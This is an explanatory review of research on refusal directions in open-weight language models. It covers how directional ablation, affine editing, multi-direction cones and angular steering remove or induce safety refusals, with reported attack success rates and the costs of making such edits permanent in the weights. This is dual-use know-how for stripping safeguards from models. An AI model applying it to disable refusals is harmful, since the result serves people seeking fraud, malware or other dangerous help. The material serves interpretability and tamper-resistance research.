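# Nonlinear refusal geometry and the removal of refusal from open-weight language models

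## What is a refusal direction, and why does access to the weights matter?

A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal state along which harmful and harmless requests differ on average, and which influences whether the model answers or declines a request. Developers train chat models to follow ordinary instructions and to refuse help with tasks such as fraud or writing malware. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing this direction alone stopped most refusals in 13 widely used models, with little effect on their other abilities.

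The deletion requires white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its internal states. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can only send and receive text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, so anyone who downloads one has white-box access.

### Activations, and why their direction counts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. An activation is a vector, so it has a length and a direction in a space that, in current models, has thousands of dimensions.

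Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the activation, so the activation at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream; teaching notes from the Bau Lab credit the idea to a post by the AI company Anthropic. Within a token, layers communicate only through this stream, so an edit to it reaches everything downstream. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, found that models store features in small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read.

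Most current models also rescale the activation before each block. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a constant fixed in training. For example, the toy activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) become the same vector after the division, so the next block computes the same thing from either. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe the division as placing every activation on a sphere of fixed radius, which the constants then stretch into a fixed ellipsoid. After this step, activations differ only in their position on the ellipsoid, which depends on their direction. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, likewise conclude that the next block's computation depends on direction far more than on scale. Activations get longer with depth as updates accumulate,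 but RMSNorm cancels any overall rescaling (*GeoNorm*, 2026).

Length still matters, because the block receives a normalised copy of the activation but the model adds the block's update to the original. Adding (1, 0) to the short activation above turns it by about 8 degrees, while adding the same update to the long one turns it by less than 1 degree. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer (2025)* explains that a late layer therefore has to produce a larger update than an early one to have the same influence, because its update is added to a longer vector.

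*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence on the separate roles of an activation's direction and length. Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple linear classifiers to recognise a concept from activations in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing. Length still affected how fluent the text stayed when activations were altered strongly. The concepts tested were truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy. However, Vu and Nguyen did find that normalised activations for harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides along the refusal direction in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

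### Two averages and a subtraction

The standard way to find a refusal direction is difference-in-means. Researchers run a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at the same place each time, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions of each kind. Averaging cancels out features specific to a single request, such as its topic or wording, and the subtraction leaves the systematic differences between the two sets.

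What the refusal direction represents remains somewhat open. It could be the model's tendency to decline, the harmfulness of the request, or even a difference in style between the two collections of test questions. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional name and allow that the vector might stand for "harm" or "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal (2026)* applies the same recipe to newer Qwen and Llama models but defines the direction slightly differently, splitting the prompts by whether the model refused them, regardless of whether they were harmful. The distinction between harmfulness and refusal may be real, since *Minionese (2026)*, a study of safety across languages, cites later work that finds a separate direction for each.

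A difference between averages is only a correlation. To show that the direction influences behaviour one has to intervene on it, and the basic intervention is directional ablation. Let h be an activation and r the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Then

h' = h − (h·r)r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from h. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h·r is 3 and h' is (0, 4). The new activation is perpendicular to r, so applying the formula again would change nothing. Its length also falls from 5 to 4, though the next normalisation largely removes that difference. In a real model, the operation sets the coordinate along r to zero and leaves the coordinates along all perpendicular directions unchanged. Activation addition instead adds the difference vector to the activation, which moves a harmless request's activation towards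 the region where those of harmful requests are usually found.

Difference-in-means yields a candidate direction at every point where one can record activations. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal most suppressed refusal, provided that adding it also induced refusal and removing it had little effect on harmless answers. They then tested these effects on new instructions.

### What the 2024 experiments found

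The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They searched the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and used a classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to rate whether the content was safe. Refusals fell and unsafe answers rose across the models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two scores measure different things, because an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily unsafe. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, for example, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 did not refuse but explained that the Earth is round.

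Adding the vector also worked, making models refuse many of 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Together, the two tests support the paper's claim that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, at least on these prompts. They do not rule out other directions that would also pass.

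Arditi and colleagues then made the deletion permanent by changing the weights, and tested the result on 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench. The figures below are harmful-compliance rates, which papers usually call attack success rates. Each is the percentage of harmful requests for which a judge, here HarmBench's own classifier, rates the answer as harmful. A system prompt is the standing instruction that an operator places before the conversation.

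| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

With its default system prompt, the edited 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model still gave a harmful answer to fewer than one request in twenty. Llama-2's default prompt spells out safety rules and Qwen's does not, but Llama-2 also seems to be more responsive to such instructions in general. When the researchers gave Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, their rates of harmful answers barely changed (from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model). Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, against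 76.7% and 5.9 points for Qwen 7B.

In one model family, an instruction in the system prompt could restore much of the model's tendency to decline requests after the refusal direction was removed. This offers little protection, because whoever runs the weights also chooses the system prompt. It is more useful as evidence about the mechanism, since something other than that direction must be able to make the model decline. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether to call that "refusal" or just obedience to the system prompt.

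The edit had little effect on other abilities. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 after the edit, down from 79.9, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 90.8, down from 91.2. Excluding TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, the average loss across benchmarks was under one percentage point. Two models lost more. Qwen 7B lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K (from 48.1 to 41.8), and Yi 34B lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because the test's questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. That is plausible, but it also means that the edit changes answers to such questions that nobody would have wanted refused. They consider all their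 measures of coherence (whether the edited model still writes fluent and relevant text) flawed in some way.

In a comparison in the paper's appendix, subtracting the full difference vector from every activation suppresses refusal about as well as ablation does, but it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In Llama-3 8B, the prediction error on text of the kind the model itself writes was 0.195 before any change, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Both interventions use the same direction, so the damage can depend on how an intervention changes activations along it. Ablation removes only the refusal component that an activation already has. Subtraction moves every activation by a fixed amount, including those of harmless requests, which have little of that component and so end up in a region the model's activations rarely occupy.

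Safety training does not seem to create the direction from nothing. Arditi and colleagues checked the base versions of four models, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Their activations were already highly similar to the refusal direction on harmful prompts, but not on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal. If so, the connection between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them may be fairly narrow, which would help explain why such a small edit works.

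### Run time, weights and who can reach them

Directional ablation can be done at run time or by editing the weights. At run time, software intercepts the model's activations and removes the component along r each time. The stored weights don't change, so switching the software off restores the original behaviour. Alternatively, someone can edit the weights once so that no part of the model ever adds anything along r. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent. The residual stream is a sum, so if none of its terms has a component along r, the sum has none either, and the software would have nothing to remove.

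The edited weights are an ordinary model file, which people can copy, share and run with standard software without knowing what a refusal direction is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework (2026)* warns that one such modification can give many users a model with compromised safeguards.

A customer of a hosted service can't do any of this. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* defines black-box access as the ability to query a model through an external interface and observe its outputs, without seeing its weights or activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations (2026)* groups intermediate arrangements, such as a limited view of some internal values, as grey-box access. Definitions of white-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access (2026)* includes the training data and the training pipeline, which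 someone who has only downloaded a model often lacks, but directional ablation doesn't require either.

A hosted service has other defences besides trained refusal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that operators commonly filter harmful inputs and outputs, and that they can monitor use and withdraw a model that causes problems. A developer may ship filters with open weights, but users can leave them off. Trained refusal is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, and it is one of the few safeguards a downloaded model still has. Removing it therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted service with several layers of protection.

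How much ablation added to the danger is a matter of judgement. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) could already undo refusal, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it as one way malicious actors can remove safeguards from open models. According to the same report, many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to do this. Ablation makes it somewhat easier, since it needs no examples of harmful answers and, by Arditi and colleagues' estimate, costs under $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that ablation "marginally" eased the removal of safeguards and did not substantially alter the risk of releasing weights. That conclusion seems right for the models of 2024, but it rests partly on how little harm those models could do, and they expected that to change.

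Later work complicates the single-direction account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models (2026)* reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and Vu and Nguyen propose rotating activations within a plane instead of deleting a component. A better account of the geometry might allow cleaner removal, but the simple method already lowers average benchmark scores by less than a point, which leaves little to improve. There is more room for improvement in exceptions such as Qwen 7B's arithmetic and Llama-2 under its system prompt, and perhaps in models trained since. Even if attackers gain nothing from the geometry, it matters to anyone trying to build refusal that survives tampering, because a defence designed around one direction may fail if other directions can serve the same function.

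## In what sense is refusal geometry nonlinear?

Directional ablation assumes that one coordinate measures refusal and that a value of zero means no refusal. Researchers who find this too simple often call refusal "nonlinear", but the word covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

| Claim | What it means | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
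| Offset | The neutral value along the refusal direction is not zero | Harmless activations sit far from zero along the direction, and moving activations to their usual value works better than moving them to zero |
| Several directions | Refusal uses more than one direction, all of them straight | Different kinds of refusal give directions that differ by more than sampling error, and removing one leaves refusals that removing another would stop |
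| Cone | Every positive mixture of certain directions controls refusal | Mixtures sampled at random from the set work when tested |
| Curves or clusters | Activations lie in regions that no fixed linear map can capture | A nonlinear classifier predicts refusal better than the best linear one on new requests, or an edit that varies with the activation succeeds where every fixed edit fails |

Only curvature would prevent a fixed edit from removing refusal. If refusal has an offset, spans several directions or forms a cone, a fixed edit can still work, though it may have to set a different value or cover more coordinates.

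### The neutral point need not be zero

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing makes zero a natural default for an activation. Suppose that harmless requests typically have a coordinate of 5 along the refusal direction and harmful ones a coordinate of 8. Ablation moves both to 0, which is further from the harmless value than the harmful requests were to begin with. It would make more sense to move them to 5. With r as before and m as the average activation for harmless requests, the corrected edit is

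h' = h − (h·r)r + (m·r)r

The last term puts back the amount of r that a harmless request usually has. If m·r is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary ablation. An affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant, isn't strictly linear, but it keeps straight lines straight, so an offset involves no curvature.

Marshall and colleagues tested the idea on ten open-weight models, using Llama 3 70B to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Ordinary ablation made an RWKV model, a recurrent network that reads text by updating a running state, produce strings of random characters, while the corrected version produced readable text. In Llama 3 8B, they compared their affine method, which can also add back a chosen amount of refusal, with plain activation addition. With addition alone, whether the model refused still depended on the prompt, because harmful requests start with more of the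 refusal component than harmless ones. The affine method made refusal rates nearly equal for harmful and harmless prompts, but only at settings slightly beyond those the theory predicts. They suggest that the direction may be flawed or that the projection may not erase everything. A more sophisticated linear erasure method did not help and often made results worse.

The offset probably matters much less in the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, where m·r was small because harmless requests had little of the refusal component. The evidence that the correction can repair a broken model comes from one network with an unusual design, and the researchers who tested it chose where to intervene by inspecting the results.

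### Different refusals give different directions

A difference-in-means direction depends on which refusals go into the average. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts refusals from four datasets into 11 categories. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are unrelated to harm and cover requests that are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat the model as a person. One consists of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. The researchers computed a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared the directions in Gemma 2 9B by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

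The directions for hate speech and crime were close, with a similarity of 0.92. Those for wrongly refused requests and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at −0.06, and typical pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Sampling error can't explain the spread, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. Topic and wording might explain part of it, since incomplete requests differ from ordinary ones in more than whether the model refuses them.

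Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. In the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since a model that refuses nearly everything leaves little room for differences. At an intermediate strength, Gemma's refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, while its refusals of harmful ones stayed between 91% and 99%. The researchers interpret all the directions as increasing the same tendency to refuse, some faster than others. The style of the refusals differed more clearly. All of Gemma's refusals cited its limits as an AI when the added direction came from requests that treat the model as a person, while 72% cited safety or ethics with the hate-speech direction. The contrast was weaker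 in Llama 3 8B.

Removing directions gave different results. In Gemma, removing a single category's direction ended at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set, and ten of the eleven directions ended fewer than 5%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories reportedly ended 70% to 87% of refusals across the three models, and the researchers infer that refusal has a shared core. The appendix makes this less convincing, because these figures match the best results from several ways of choosing the prompts, and Qwen's matches the result for a set drawn from one dataset. When the researchers took equal numbers of prompts from all 11 categories and repeated the draw five times, the average was 35% in Qwen, 38% in Llama and 46% in Gemma. Success evidently depends heavily on which prompts are used to compute a direction, so a failed removal is weak evidence that a category has its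 own mechanism.

Better evidence comes from the refusals that remain after one safety-derived direction is removed. The three models then refused at most 11% of test requests about hate speech or crime, but they still refused between 28% and 49% of requests that were ambiguous, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. This suggests that the safety direction is only part of what produces those remaining refusals.

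The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category they listed the 1,000 features in Gemma that best distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. Lists this long probably include many features with little bearing on refusal, but the overlap would help explain why such different directions have similar effects when added.

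Other work also points to several dimensions but measures them differently. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for wrongly refused requests are more spread out than those for refused harmful requests, with more principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) needed to account for 80% of their variance. Variance also reflects topic and wording, so the number of components is not a count of the directions that control refusal. *Minionese* credits the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal to Zhao and colleagues, who extracted the first at the user's instruction and the second at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. These two directions correspond to different steps in processing one request, whereas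 the 11 categories differ in the reason for refusing.

None of these results requires curvature. Eleven directions span at most an 11-dimensional subspace, and deleting a subspace is a linear operation, just like deleting one direction.

### Cones, and why perpendicular does not mean independent

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They count a direction as controlling refusal if adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely and removing it stops refusals without disturbing answers to harmless requests. They then looked for concept cones, each spanned by a set of perpendicular directions whose positive mixtures all control refusal too.

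A toy model shows how a cone can arise. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates add up to more than 1.5, with harmful requests at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Deleting either coordinate of a harmful request leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Deleting the component along the diagonal leaves a sum of 0, and deleting the component along any other direction between the axes leaves a sum between 0 and 1. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless request makes the model refuse. However, deleting the component along (1, −1) does nothing, because a harmful request has no component in that direction. The directions that work therefore include every positive mixture of the two axes but not every mixture with a minus sign, so they form a cone rather than a whole plane.

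Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring how often deleting a direction led to a harmful answer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions rose, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of more dimensions levelled off at four. Larger models may support larger cones because their activations have more room for perpendicular directions. Activations have 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

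A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one mechanism for refusal. The toy model, for example, has a two-dimensional cone but determines whether to refuse by comparing one sum with one threshold. Testing whether two directions belong to separate mechanisms requires removing one and checking whether this affects the other.

If the two directions, r and v, are perpendicular, deleting v leaves the component along r unchanged at that layer, but it can still change the component along r at later layers, because they may compute the amount of r partly from the amount of v. Suppose that h is (3, 4), that the first coordinate is the amount of r and the second the amount of v, and that the next block adds the second coordinate to the first whenever the second is positive. Without the edit, the amount of r grows from 3 to 7. After v is deleted, it stays at 3.

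Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, deleted each in turn, and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Each deletion weakened the other direction in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if deleting either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. This criterion accounts for nonlinear effects inside the network that a check for perpendicularity misses.

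Several directions nearly met the criterion, and deleting any one of them still suppressed refusal, though each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together suppressed refusal more than deleting one, and deleting four suppressed it more than deleting the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no similar improvement. Changing only the prompt could also weaken one of the independent directions.

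This is the best evidence so far that safety refusal depends on more than one internal signal. It is weaker evidence for several complete mechanisms, because signals that don't affect each other can still be combined later, as they are in the toy model, and the criterion doesn't test for that. Wollschläger and colleagues also caution that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

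For removing refusal cleanly, the single-direction results may matter more than the cones. In all seven models compared, deleting an optimised direction lowered the TruthfulQA score less than deleting the difference-in-means direction. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 with the optimised direction and to 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction. Both edits are ordinary directional ablation, so choosing a better direction can reduce the damage without changing the geometry of the edit.

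### Why a plot is weak evidence of curvature

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case for curvature. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through six models with about 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, and used three methods to reduce the activations to a few dimensions for plotting. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together.

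Hildebrandt and colleagues scored the separation between the harmful and harmless groups on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. In every model, the nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, separated the groups better than PCA, which is linear. The best scores ranged from −0.40 to −0.51 for PCA, −0.60 to −0.73 for t-SNE and −0.65 to −0.89 for UMAP. The largest gap was in Qwen2 1.5B, where PCA reached −0.44 and UMAP −0.89. Some plots also showed smaller clusters within the harmful or the harmless group. The researchers conclude that refusal is "inherently nonlinear and multidimensional".

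The conclusion doesn't follow, because PCA poorly represents linear methods in general. It finds the directions of greatest variation without using information about which requests are harmful. If topic and length vary more than harmfulness, the plot will show topic and length, and harmful and harmless requests may overlap even though a flat boundary separates them perfectly in the full space. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) notes that standard linear methods tend to destroy structure when forced into two or three dimensions. A fair test would check whether a nonlinear classifier outperforms a linear one when both are trained on the full activations.

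The high scores of the nonlinear methods are also hard to interpret. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove that the same t-SNE plot can come from data whose clusters are far apart or barely apart, because adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change the plot. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so the distances are 1 and 3. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8, which almost removes the clusters, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same plot. They also show a plot with two clear clusters made from points that are nearly equal distances from one another.

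Hildebrandt and colleagues computed their separation score from distances in the reduced data, and t-SNE distorts those distances. The proof doesn't cover UMAP, but UMAP also gives up accurate distances to keep neighbours together, so its scores deserve similar caution.

Even if the clusters are real, two compact, well-separated clusters are about the easiest case for a linear classifier. The study didn't test what the smaller clusters contain, so they could be topics such as fraud and weapons. It also grouped prompts by whether they were harmful, not whether the model refused them, and it didn't intervene on the activations. The plots are a reason to look for curvature, but they don't show that a fixed linear or affine edit would fail. Later work with learned rotations and nonlinear maps tests this more directly.

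### One direction can be enough even if there are many

The remaining conflict is between the original finding that one direction controls refusal and later findings that many do. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) helps clarify this conflict by defining a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that together reliably control it. Using more directions should improve control up to that number, after which it should level off. Adding the directions must produce the behaviour and deleting them must suppress it, and an answer counts as a success only if it is coherent.

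Steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed to steer refusal, whereas the dimension of a cone is the number of perpendicular directions that would each suffice on its own. The toy model above has a steering dimensionality of one and a two-dimensional cone. A model can therefore need only one direction even when many would work.

Wang and colleagues tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction controlled refusal of harmful requests nearly as well as several. Of the three statistical methods they used to build the subspaces, all gave effective control in Qwen and two did in Llama, which agrees with the finding that different directions can each suffice. Deleting three or more dimensions began to damage coherence in Qwen, so the evidence that extra dimensions add little control in that model comes mainly from comparing one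 dimension with two.

Wang and colleagues also studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Five dimensions did not reliably control these refusals. Deleting the dimensions hardly reduced the refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed them only by making the output considerably less coherent. They conclude that this kind of refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

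That may be right, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of refusal. For safety refusal, the researchers compared activations on harmful and harmless requests before the model had answered. For instructed refusal, they compared activations at the end of a refusing answer and a helpful answer to the same question. That second comparison may capture what a finished refusal looks like but not what causes the model to refuse. The failure at five dimensions could therefore come from how the subspace was found, and it doesn't show whether the missing structure is curved or is linear with more than five dimensions.

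Another of their results avoids this problem. Deleting the safety subspace stopped most refusals of harmful requests, even when the model was instructed to decline them, but it had little effect when the model was instructed to refuse everything. This is consistent with the 11-category study, in which refusals of ambiguous or impossible requests survived removal of the safety direction. It may also be relevant to the effect of Llama-2's default system prompt after ablation, although that prompt was about safety, and a safety instruction did not have this effect in the two newer models.

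How the signals combine matters as much as how many there are. In the toy model they add up, and losing either one brings the total below the threshold. If the model instead refused whenever either signal was present, adding either one would still cause a refusal, but deleting one would not prevent refusal because the other would still trigger it. Safety refusal in current models behaves more like the sum, since deleting one well-chosen direction usually stops it. Across different kinds of refusal, the pattern looks more like the second rule, since adding almost any of the directions makes the model refuse, while deleting the safety direction leaves many other refusals in place.

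It is still unclear how the directions and subspaces found in different studies relate to one another. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a fast method for finding multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, but leaves this comparison to future work. Two methods could return different bases for the same subspace or overlapping parts of a larger one, and counting the directions from either method would not distinguish these cases.

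## How does turning an activation differ from deleting a direction?

Directional ablation deletes the part of an activation that lies along the refusal direction, which shortens the activation. Rotation-based steering turns the activation within a plane and keeps its length. Vu and Nguyen argue that changing only the direction should suit the model better, because normalisation makes each block respond far more to an activation's direction than to its length. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an activation can keep its length and still lose most of what it represented. "Turning" also covers two operations that behave quite differently.

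### Three operations on two toy activations

Suppose activations have only three coordinates. The first axis is the refusal direction, and the first two axes span the steering plane, in which activations turn. The third coordinate stands for everything else the activation represents. The activation h = (3, 4, 12) could come from a harmful request, and k = (−3, 4, 12) from a harmless one. Both have length 13, and they are 6 apart.

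A turn affects only the first two coordinates. In both activations they form an arrow of length 5, at about 53 degrees from the first axis in h and 127 degrees in k. A turn can rotate each arrow *to* a chosen angle or *by* a chosen angle. Turning to 0 degrees points both arrows along the first axis, while turning by 90 degrees adds 90 degrees to each arrow's current angle.

| Operation | h becomes | k becomes | Length afterwards | Distance between them |
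|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the first axis | (0, 4, 12) | (0, 4, 12) | 12.65 | 0 |
| Turn to angle 0 | (5, 0, 12) | (5, 0, 12) | 13 | 0 |
| Turn by 90 degrees | (−4, 3, 12) | (−4, −3, 12) | 13 | 6 |

A turn by a fixed angle is a linear map, like ablation. The 90-degree turn replaces the first two coordinates (x, y) with (−y, x). It preserves distances as well as lengths, and turning back by 90 degrees recovers the original activations exactly. Ablation is irreversible because it sets the coordinate to zero whether it was 3 or −3.

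Turning an activation to a target angle is nonlinear. A linear map gives the same result whether one adds two activations before or after applying it, but this turn does not. The sum of h and k is (0, 8, 24), which the turn to angle 0 changes to (8, 0, 24). Turning h and k separately and then adding them gives (10, 0, 24). The results differ because the amount of turning depends on the activation, with h turning by 53 degrees and k by 127.

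Turning to a target angle erases differences in angle within the plane but keeps differences in the arrow's length. This makes h and k identical, while the activation (6, 8, 12), whose arrow has length 10, becomes (10, 0, 12) and stays distinct from them. Ablation also erases one number per activation, but it erases the first coordinate instead of the angle, so neither operation preserves more differences in general. Ablation sends (3, 4, 12) and (0, 4, 12) to the same point, while turning to angle 0 keeps them apart, at (5, 0, 12) and (4, 0, 12). Turning merges (3, 4, 12) and (3, −4, 12), which ablation keeps apart.

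A turn keeps an activation's length but can still move it farther than ablation does. Ablation moves h and k by 3 units each and shortens them by less than 3%. Turning to angle 0 moves h by 4.5 units and k by 8.9, and turning by 90 degrees moves both by 7.1. Angle 0 points along the refusal direction, so a fairer comparison is a turn to 90 degrees, which removes the refusal component just as ablation does. It sends both activations to (0, 5, 12), a move of 3.2 units. The second coordinate grows from 4 to 5 to make up for the length lost on the first axis. If the second axis carries another feature, the edit strengthens that feature only to keep the length.

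Vu and Nguyen also propose an adaptive version that turns only activations with a positive component along the refusal direction. In the example, it would turn h and leave k unchanged. This is a sensible way to spare harmless requests, which tend to have a negative component in the models they studied. The condition is unrelated to length, and one could add it to ablation too.

### When ablation is a turn

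Vu and Nguyen show that ablation is itself a turn to 90 degrees once one ignores differences in length. Any activation is the sum of a part along the refusal direction r and a part perpendicular to it:

h = (h·r)r + h⊥

Ablation leaves h⊥, which is (0, 4, 12) in the example and lies at 90 degrees to r. Stretching it back to length 13 gives (0, 4.11, 12.33). Turning h, which lies at about 77 degrees to r, by 13 degrees away from r gives the same vector. For k, which lies at 103 degrees, the turn is 13 degrees towards r. RMSNorm removes the difference in length between the ablated and turned activations before the next block uses them, so the block computes the same thing either way. For the same reason, adding a multiple of r amounts to turning the activation towards r, and subtracting one to turning it away, though neither can turn it a full 180 degrees.

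Deleting a direction is exactly equivalent to turning the activation only when the activation's length is fixed. Ablation shortens the activation slightly, so each later update is slightly larger relative to it. Vu and Nguyen therefore describe the older methods as approximate rotations in practice.

The two methods also turn h in different planes. Ablation turns it in the plane that contains h and r, a plane that changes from one activation to the next, while Vu and Nguyen's method uses one fixed plane for the whole model. In the example, turning h to 90 degrees in the fixed plane gives (0, 5, 12), which points about 4 degrees away from the ablated vector.

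At larger angles, the choice of plane matters much more. A turn in the plane that contains h and r can change every part of h, because h lies entirely in that plane. Turning h to angle 0 there gives (13, 0, 0), which keeps the length of h but leaves only the refusal component. Turning it to 270 degrees gives (0, −4.11, −12.33), which reverses every other feature. A turn in the fixed plane always leaves the third coordinate at 12.

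Vu and Nguyen's experiments support this. When they turned activations in the plane containing h and r, which changes with the activation, benchmark accuracy fell substantially except near 90 degrees, where the turn amounts to ablation. They also measured the perplexity of answers produced at angles all round the circle. Perplexity is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it peaked at 33.5 with the changing plane and 2.7 with the fixed one. The result for Llama 3.2 3B is less clear, because the changing plane gave a higher peak but a lower average. A low average doesn't always mean better text, since repetitive text is also easy to predict. Both kinds of turn keep the activation's length, so length can't explain the difference.

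### Does the target-angle formula change the length?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue that the turn to a target angle doesn't keep the length after all. The formula they criticise is

h' = h − p + |p|(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where p is the part of h inside the steering plane, |p| is the length of that part, θ is the target angle, and b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The formula takes out the old arrow and puts in a new one of the same length at angle θ. According to their Proposition 1, this changes the activation's length in general. They believe that the change pushes activations outside their normal range, which would explain why the older method often produced incoherent text in small models.

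Dang and Ngo's appendix proof considers θ = 0, which they treat as the case where h should not change. They show that h' still differs from h unless p already points along b₁, and conclude that h' and h must have different lengths. This doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length. In the example, the formula with θ = 0 changes (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have length 13.

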